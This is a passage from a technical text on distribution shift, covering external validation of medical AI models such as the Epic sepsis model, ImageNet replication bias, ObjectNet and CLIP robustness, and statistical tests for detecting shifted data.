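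A threshold can also fail in a way that no change in the disease rate explains. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested three networks that judge whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant. All three had learned from the same 516 images from Duke University. For each network, the researchers chose a threshold that missed fewer than 20% of the malignant test images at Duke, then applied it unchanged to 103 images from Emory University. Their counts give these results:

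| Network | AUC, Duke | AUC, Emory | Sensitivity, Duke | Sensitivity, Emory | Specificity, Duke | Specificity, Emory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | 83% | 96% | 57% | 14% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 81% | 81% | 81% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 81% | 96% | 83% | 43% |

IAIA-BL classified 91 of the 103 Emory images as malignant, although only 27 were. Benign masses at Emory must have received higher scores than those at Duke, because the lower proportion of malignant masses (26% of images, compared with 46% at Duke) can't change specificity alone. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cancers. It would not restore the AUC, which fell by 0.12 on average.

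The evidence that AUC fell is weaker than the evidence that the thresholds failed, because each network's 95% intervals for the two sites overlap. AUC fell for all three networks, but these results are not independent because the networks shared training images, test images and an underlying architecture.

### Case mix

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of patients, just as overall error does. A model that detects 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones has a sensitivity of 88% at a referral hospital where 80% of the cancers are advanced, and 67% at a screening clinic where 80% are early. Specificity similarly depends on how many of the patients without the disease have another illness that resembles it. The correction for label shift doesn't help here, because the mix of patients within each class has changed.

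*Artificial intelligence in spinal fracture imaging* (2026), a review, cites sensitivities from 54.9% to 87.2% for tools that detect broken neck bones on CT scans, and notes that models do worse on old fractures. According to the review, a likely cause of this range, besides any differences between the algorithms, is that the studies had different mixes of cases and excluded different patients.

One such tool came from a 2022 competition held by the Radiological Society of North America. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) compare its results on the competition's data with its results at a trauma centre that had supplied none of that data. Sensitivity was similar, at 85% and 86%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70% at the trauma centre. They suggest that changes in older patients' spines, or poorer scans, may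 have caused the extra false alarms.

The misread scans often showed advanced degenerative disease. But the trauma centre's patients were only 4.5 years older on average than those in the competition (58 compared with 53.5), and ages in both groups varied widely, so the age difference alone is unlikely to explain the 24-point drop. The test also included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 95% confidence interval for the 70% specificity runs from about 55% to 82%. Adjusting the threshold would not have fully solved the problem, because the AUC also fell, from 0.95 to 0.85 according to figures in *SpineMAE*, which describes a rival model.

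Half of the 100 patients had fractures, which makes the tool's positive results look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. Given the tool's sensitivity and specificity at the trauma centre, a positive result is right 74% of the time when half the patients have a fracture, but 13% of the time when 5% do.

A different neck-fracture tool did much better on varied data. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9% on 328 patients from American and French sources, scanned on machines from five manufacturers. Specificity is measured only on the patients without fractures, whose mean age was 52, compared with 61 for those with fractures. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the tool raises false alarms in old people with worn spines.

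Skin cancer provides a more severe example. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up images of seven kinds of skin lesion, mostly from Vienna. They then tested it on BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona, without further training. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas the network detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

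The Viennese figures are slightly too high because pictures of the same lesion appeared in both the training and test data. Splitting by lesion lowered the accuracy to 79.5%. The drop in Barcelona was much larger and has several possible causes. The Barcelona melanomas may have been earlier or less typical, the cameras may have differed, or the doctors may have photographed a different selection of lesions. The network may also have ranked lesions fairly well by their probability of melanoma but still misclassified the melanomas, because it picks the most probable of seven classes and two thirds of its training images showed ordinary moles. Separating these explanations would require melanomas of similar thickness and body site, photographed with both sets of cameras.

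Moffett and colleagues had the same difficulty with the breast images. Emory's patients were somewhat younger than Duke's. All of Emory's images came from Hologic machines, while four fifths of Duke's came from GE machines, and Emory had processed its images with different software. The researchers found that every kind of shift Castro and colleagues distinguish was relevant, but they could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

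### How far performance usually falls

Suleman and colleagues searched for studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI scans on both internal and external data. Only six studies qualified, out of 342 records. The median fall in AUC on external data was about 0.03. Four of the studies gave specificity for both kinds of data. It fell by 24 points in the neck-fracture study and by 1 point in another, and rose by 4 and 1.8 points in the other two. The review's abstract reports a larger fall in specificity than in AUC, up to 24 points, but that figure comes from the neck-fracture study alone.

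An earlier review of 86 algorithms, cited by Suleman and colleagues, found that 81% did worse on external data and that nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The typical loss can therefore be small even when the risk of a large one is substantial, and a hospital can't tell from the median which it will get.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external tests of prediction models from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software.

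| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in external tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

The deterioration model did about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported, so a large drop in performance is not inevitable. Not all the gaps in the other rows come from differences in patients, because a model's developer and its outside testers may define the outcome differently.

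### Labels that mean different things

The breast-mass study allows an unusual comparison because IAIA-BL and the other two networks performed two tasks on the same images. They classified the edge of each mass, for instance as smooth or spiky, and predicted whether the mass was malignant. Both universities used biopsies to determine malignancy, but edge type is a matter of opinion. One radiologist labelled all of Duke's edges, for both training and testing, while several labelled Emory's.

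At Emory, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.19 for malignancy and by 0.27 to 0.32 for the type of edge. The patients and machines were the same for both tasks, so disagreement between radiologists is a plausible reason for the larger drop. Different image processing is another, since it may affect fine detail at an edge more. If disagreement is the reason, part of the loss is not due to the networks' analysis of the images, because even a network that reproduced the Duke radiologist's opinions perfectly would be marked wrong wherever Emory's radiologists would have disagreed with them.

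Labels taken from hospital records reflect what staff did as well as what the patient had. A billing code depends on local billing habits. A definition that requires an order for antibiotics includes only patients whose doctors suspected an infection.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often struggle to recognise as it develops. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model uses a patient's health record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes.

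In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

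The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two differences in the labels. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was less useful to hospitals and patients.

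Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at the one used. Tuning is a better argument, because refitting a model to local data can change how it ranks patients. Identifying the 183 patients could have helped them, but they were only 7% of those with sepsis.

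*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, measured how much the timing of the scores matters. For each of 77,582 hospital stays, it took the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen moment.

| Scores included | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
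| Scores before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

All three rows use the same model, hospital and definition of sepsis. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment. An alert at that point gives the doctor no new information. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

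This leak explains only part of the fall from 0.87. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model less information about each patient and gives septic patients fewer chances to reach a high score, because they met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours.

The patients also affected performance. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the first version at nine other hospitals. The AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at one where 4% did. Pure label shift would have left the AUC unchanged, so hospitals with more sepsis probably also have more complicated patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict.

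Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
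| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it depends far less on clinicians' actions.

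A threshold chosen at one site still doesn't transfer to another. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get many more false alarms. The disease rate also affects the share of alerts that are correct. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

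These results leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

The definition of sepsis still required a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and so help create the label that makes the alert correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the new version was introduced, which is evidence against a large effect. However, the older version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so past rates may include the same effect. Every site had also tuned the model, so the study can't show how well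 it works without tuning. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in every group, but is then used at a hospital where it is right for only 60% of one group. If that group makes up 5% of the patients, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points to 88.5%, a drop few teams would investigate. Averaging causes a similar problem in training, where a group that makes up 2% of the examples usually contributes little to the average loss that the model learns to reduce.

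On HAM10000, Vaussenat and colleagues' network classified 81.7% of images correctly but recognised only 15.7% of dermatofibromas, a benign growth with 115 images in the collection. Rarity doesn't fully explain this, since the network recognised 84.5% of vascular lesions, which had only 142 images, perhaps because they look more distinctive. It also missed more than half of melanomas, although the collection has 1,113 melanoma images. Counting the training examples in each group is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance in each group.

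In a starker case from Patel and colleagues' review, Epic's readmission model, which had a pooled AUC of 0.70, scored 0.51, about the same as guessing, among 467 patients who were receiving intravenous antibiotics after leaving hospital. Case mix may explain part of the drop. Patients chosen for one demanding treatment resemble each other more than a whole hospital's patients do, and similar patients are harder for any model to rank. Whatever the reason, the model is no use to a clinic that treats only such patients.

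A model can also score poorly on a subgroup because of how a team assembled its test set. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) report that their model detected only 39.6% of external cases of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. A shortage of training examples can't explain this, since diabetic retinopathy was the largest of the four classes in training. But the external images of diabetic retinopathy came from one database and those of the other three classes from another. The test therefore can't show whether the model is poor at recognising the disease in new patients or has trouble with that database's images.

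A planned check of subgroups can miss a problem if the groups are small. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the second Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. But Michigan's data included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.82 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the model could perform considerably worse than average for a group without the difference showing up in the comparison.

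## ImageNet: a copied test set that turned out to differ

A data set built to copy an existing one can still have a different distribution. Recht and colleagues built new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets to match the originals as closely as they could, but every model they tested did worse on the new images. Later work traced most of the ImageNet drop in accuracy to how Recht and colleagues had matched the new set to the old one.

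### How the researchers copied the test sets

The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues looked up each CIFAR-10 picture's keyword and drew new pictures from the most common keywords in nearly the same proportions. The proportions matter because a class can have an odd mix of members. For example, the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked candidates, as the original student labellers had done, and another rejected unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates of the old pictures, they had a test set of about 2,000 pictures.

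For ImageNet, they copied the development set of 50,000 pictures, because most publications report accuracy on it. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes, mostly among photos from the year after the original collection ended, and downloaded 208,145 candidates. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet.

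Many of the candidates did not show the right object, so the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that contained a named object. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid included some old ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequency in the same way for old and new pictures.

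For each class, they sorted the old pictures into five bands of selection frequency and chose ten new pictures with the same spread across the bands. They then checked every picture by hand. In one round, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues. The finished set had 10,000 pictures with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

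### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are four of the ImageNet models, from older to newer:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
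| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |

On CIFAR-10, none of the 34 models moved more than four places. Straight lines fitted the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

For a CIFAR-10 model that scores 93.0% on the old test set, the line predicts 84.5% on the new one. The VGG network that scored 93.0% on the old set got 84.9% on the new one.

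Both slopes are above 1, whereas years of overfitting to the old test pictures would have pushed them well below it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the straight lines that also allows for the ceiling of 100% on accuracy. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets a picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over a test set gives:

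accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy gives its probit, which has no upper limit. If the new pictures are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every classifier's probit falls by the same amount. This is almost exactly what happened on CIFAR-10, where the probits of the early network, the VGG network and the best network each fell by about 0.45, although their drops in accuracy differed widely. The probits of the four ImageNet models in the table fell by between 0.31 and 0.36. The results therefore look like those of a uniformly harder test.

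Recht and colleagues also found no sign that tuning had inflated the old ImageNet score. As they had done for CIFAR-10, they held out some of the training pictures, retrained a network (here a ResNet-50) on the rest, and tested it on the held-out pictures. Its top-5 accuracy, which is how often the true class is among the network's five best guesses, was 92.6% on the held-out pictures, 92.5% on the old development set and 84.7% on the new set.

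To find out what made the new ImageNet pictures harder, the researchers built two more test sets from the same candidates.

| How they chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the old pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

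The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. Selection frequency clearly mattered, but it did not seem to explain the original drop, since the matched pictures had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets only appeared to match. The share of ten workers who select a picture is a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select it, so two sets matched on that estimate can still differ in the true share.

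Their example uses two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, while the coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the coins from B that land heads every time, as the coins in A do. About one fair coin in 1,024 will pass. The selected coins have the same recorded flips as those in pile A, but they are still fair and will average five heads in ten more flips. The difference doesn't show in the original flips because those flips were used to choose the coins.

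In the ImageNet copy, the share of workers who selected a picture depended partly on chance. The old pictures had already passed ImageNet's quality check, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. An old picture selected by seven of ten workers is therefore quite likely to be a clear picture that scored low by chance, while a Flickr candidate with the same score is more likely to be a doubtful picture that scored high by chance. Matching old and new pictures by score thus produces a new set whose pictures are less clear than the old ones.

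Engstrom and colleagues also worked out the size of the effect in a simplified case. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher average, in ImageNet. With n workers per picture, the matched set is a mixture of the two distributions:

share distributed like ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

The rest is distributed like the unfiltered Flickr pool. If α and β are both 2, the share of the matched set distributed like ImageNet is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40. No finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

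Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequency again, using 40 workers per picture and mixing old and new pictures in the same grids. The average was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Both were higher than before, probably because they screened their workers, but the new pictures now scored 4.5 points lower instead of 2 points higher. The original workers' judgements showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those judgements per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

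To estimate the drop between properly matched sets, they reweighted the new pictures to have the old pictures' selection frequencies. With the 40 workers' raw results, this cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. They also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, because the raw results are still slightly noisy, and this left 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. A different correction, the jackknife, left 4.6. The remainder depends on the method, but by all three estimates, selection frequency accounts for at least half of the drop.

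Recht and colleagues were thus right that the old and new distributions differed. But people also found the new pictures less clear, so the 11.7-point drop doesn't measure how much worse models do on equivalent pictures. In Engstrom and colleagues' own fit, the correction lowers the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This removes the evidence that newer models gained more on the new set than on the old, but progress on the old set still carried over in full.

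The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the pictures, from overfitting to the old set, or from matching bias that the correction missed. For example, it doesn't account for some workers selecting pictures more readily than others. Neither study measured selection frequencies for CIFAR-10, so this correction can't be applied to the drops on that dataset.

### Checking a matched split

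The same bias can affect a medical team that matches patients from two hospitals on a noisy score. Suppose true disease severity averages 70 at hospital A and 50 at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 10 at each, and a radiologist rates severity with an error whose standard deviation is also 10. The team pairs patients whom the radiologist rated 70. If severity and error are normally distributed, the patients from A have an average true severity of 70, but those from B average only 60, because on average half of the gap between their rating and B's mean is rating error. A model that does worse on milder disease would then do worse on the patients from B, and the hospital would seem to be the cause.

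To detect the problem, the team needs fresh ratings of both groups from readers who don't know which hospital a patient came from. The ratings used for matching won't reveal it, because the team chose the patients to make those ratings agree. If each patient already has several ratings, the team can match on some and check with the others. Engstrom and colleagues did this with the original workers' judgements and found that the five used for matching overstated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points. The bias is smaller with more ratings per patient, or when the two populations are already similar.

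### ObjectNet and a larger shift

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately built a test set, *ObjectNet*, that differs from ImageNet. Most ImageNet pictures show objects in typical places and positions, such as an upright chair in a living room. The researchers paid people to photograph household objects at home, and randomly assigned each photo one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. The set has 50,000 photos of 313 kinds of object, and 113 of those kinds also occur in ImageNet.

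Six ImageNet models published between 2012 and 2018 lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects, so the drop is not explained by the objects being hard for people to recognise. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that another researcher found some doubtful labels in ObjectNet, but that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

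Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to room, rotation and viewpoint. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. However, they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, which creates a gap even if the conditions have no effect. With about 40 photos per class in each room, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 to 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The experiment therefore shows a large total drop but gives weak evidence about its causes.

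Training on target data recovered part of the lost accuracy. A ResNet-152 network recognised 29% of the shared objects. Retraining its last layer on eight ObjectNet photos per class raised this to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it to 50%. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

### Predicting target accuracy from source accuracy

If most models fall near one line, a model with high target accuracy may simply be good on the source as well. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as how far a model's target accuracy exceeds what the line predicts:

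effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. On the ImageNet line above, a model with 80% accuracy on the old pictures should get 68.6% on the new ones. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 percentage points.

One study tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 trained or modified with a technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes in the data, such as those in the new ImageNet set and ObjectNet. Resistance to artificial damage, such as added blur or noise, correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the new ImageNet set.

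Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained with 300 million extra pictures dropped 7.5 points on the new ImageNet set, instead of the 8.6 expected from the line relating accuracy on the old and new sets. Another model trained on the same collection fell slightly below the line. In separate experiments, training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the line.

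*Accuracy on the Line* extended the comparison to other kinds of shift and more than 3,000 models. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line on the probit scale explains.

| Source | Target | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | New ImageNet set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Another new CIFAR-10 set | 0.997 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
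| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with uniform random noise | 0.44 |

Where models fall close to a line relating source and target accuracy, more source data, longer training and better settings raise target accuracy only as much as the line predicts from the gain in source accuracy. A high R² doesn't guarantee that if one good model beats another on the source data, it will also do so on the target data, because R² is calculated across models of very different quality. For example, the best model on the old ImageNet test set came third on the new one.

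The same study tested whether the CIFAR-10 drop comes from training on CIFAR-10. ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 still did worse on the new set than on the old one, but their drop was smaller. Part of the CIFAR-10 networks' drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new pictures being harder for networks in general.

### When the line breaks or reverses

*Accuracy on the Line* includes a theory of when to expect a linear relationship. It treats two classes as round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. In the target distribution, the clouds' centres are α times as far apart, the clouds are γ times as wide, and the centres also move in a random direction. If that direction is unrelated to the models, the probits of source and target accuracy fall close to a line with slope α/γ. The theory covers only simple classifiers, but its conditions help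 explain several exceptions.

The shift must not depend on the models. ImageNet-A fails this condition because its creators kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

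The spread must also change in the same proportion in every direction. Uniform random noise doesn't change it that way, because pictures vary far more in some directions than in others. When the researchers made the noise vary in the same pattern as CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Pretraining can change the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the shifted data if the extra training data contain information about the shift. This happened with the wildlife camera images, possibly because ImageNet has more varied viewpoints, but not with the satellite images, which were all taken from directly overhead.

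In Camelyon17, accuracy on slides from the source hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the source slides scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. One cause may be that patches from the same slide are similar, which makes the test set effectively smaller than its patch count.

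Source and target accuracy can even be negatively correlated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and features irrelevant to the class. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on an irrelevant feature of that example. This may do little harm on source data, but it causes errors if the feature behaves differently in the target data. Shortcuts can have a similar effect.

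### What web-scale training data changed

The drops above are mostly for models from 2012 to 2021 that trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so they are a poor guide to current vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions on the web. CLIP, an influential early example from 2021, can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. CLIP models did unusually well on collections of sketches and paintings meant to be unlike ImageNet, but such collections may closely resemble the web pictures that CLIP learned from.

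Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in its training data. That comparison alone doesn't show that similarity to the training data improves accuracy, since a typical drawing of a cat is both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

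The researchers therefore retrained CLIP on reduced collections of web pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every web picture that was even more similar. Each reduced collection was then no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training set was. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's advantage.

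Removing close matches still leaves many other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural photographs, excluding drawings, paintings and other renditions. This model's effective robustness on natural test photographs matched that of a model trained on the wider web collection, but its effective robustness on renditions was much lower. CLIP's success with drawings therefore depends heavily on training on drawings, even if few are close copies of the test pictures.

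For natural photographs, the same experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from resemblance, because web photographs already include many cameras, rooms and viewpoints. The new ImageNet set and ObjectNet have also been public since 2019, so they may be in newer models' training data. ObjectNet's creators put a red border one pixel wide around every picture so that others could search training collections for copies. A team that wants to know how a current model handles unfamiliar pictures should test it on a kind of picture that is rare on the web, using examples taken after the model's training data were collected.

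## Detecting a difference between data sets

A team about to use a model at a new hospital often has thousands of images from that hospital but no labels for them. The team can still test whether these images differ from the training images, and the quickest tests take minutes. It is harder to tell whether a difference makes the model less accurate, and doing so without labels always requires an assumption.

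### Comparing metadata and simple summaries

The first things to compare are the records that come with the images, such as the scanner make, image size, file type, date, and the patient's age, sex and ward. Simple summaries of the images themselves, such as mean brightness, take little longer to compare. Comparing brightness would probably have shown early on that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

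For a number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_source(v) − F_target(v)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest difference between two data sets in F(v), the share of examples with a value of v or less. If 40% of source patients but only 25% of target patients are 50 or younger, D is at least 0.15. With 500 patients in each set, chance alone produces a D above 0.086 only 5% of the time, so this would be clear evidence that the age distributions differ. For categories such as scanner make, a chi-squared test on the counts can be used to test for a difference.

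A team that tests 20 unrelated columns at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the team tests each column at the 0.25% level, and the threshold for D rises from 0.086 to 0.116. The correction prevents most false alarms but makes small differences harder to detect.

### Training a domain classifier

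Comparing one column at a time misses differences that lie in combinations of columns, and it doesn't work well for images. A domain classifier, a model trained to tell which data set an example comes from, can find both kinds of difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Mix equal numbers of examples from the two sets, and label each one by its origin.
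2. Split the mixture at random into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the origin.
4. Measure how well it does on the held-out part.
5. Calculate how often guessing would do as well.

A held-out AUC near 0.5 means this classifier detected no difference. AUC is more convenient than accuracy when the sets differ in size, because a classifier that always predicts the larger set can have high accuracy but has an AUC of 0.5.

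Medical data again has to be split by patient, or the AUC can exceed 0.5 even when both sets are random samples of the same population.

With n held-out examples, half from each set, guessing has an average accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 1/(2√n). For 200 examples the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above 55.8% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, then by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula the test would detect the difference 41% of the time with 200 held-out examples and 94% of the time with 1,000. A more flexible classifier can detect subtler differences, but it needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

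A domain classifier also helps show how two data sets differ, because the team can look at the examples it assigns most confidently to one set. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried this in *Failing Loudly* on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their tests unexpectedly detected a difference between its official training and test sets. Many of the images most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right on average.

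### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets without training a classifier. It uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples. For m source examples x and n target examples x′:

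MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) / (mn)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) adds the average similarity within the source set to the average similarity within the target set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The averages within each set exclude an example's similarity to itself. If both sets come from one distribution, examples from different sets are about as similar as examples from the same set, so the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 within the source, 0.62 within the target and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12.

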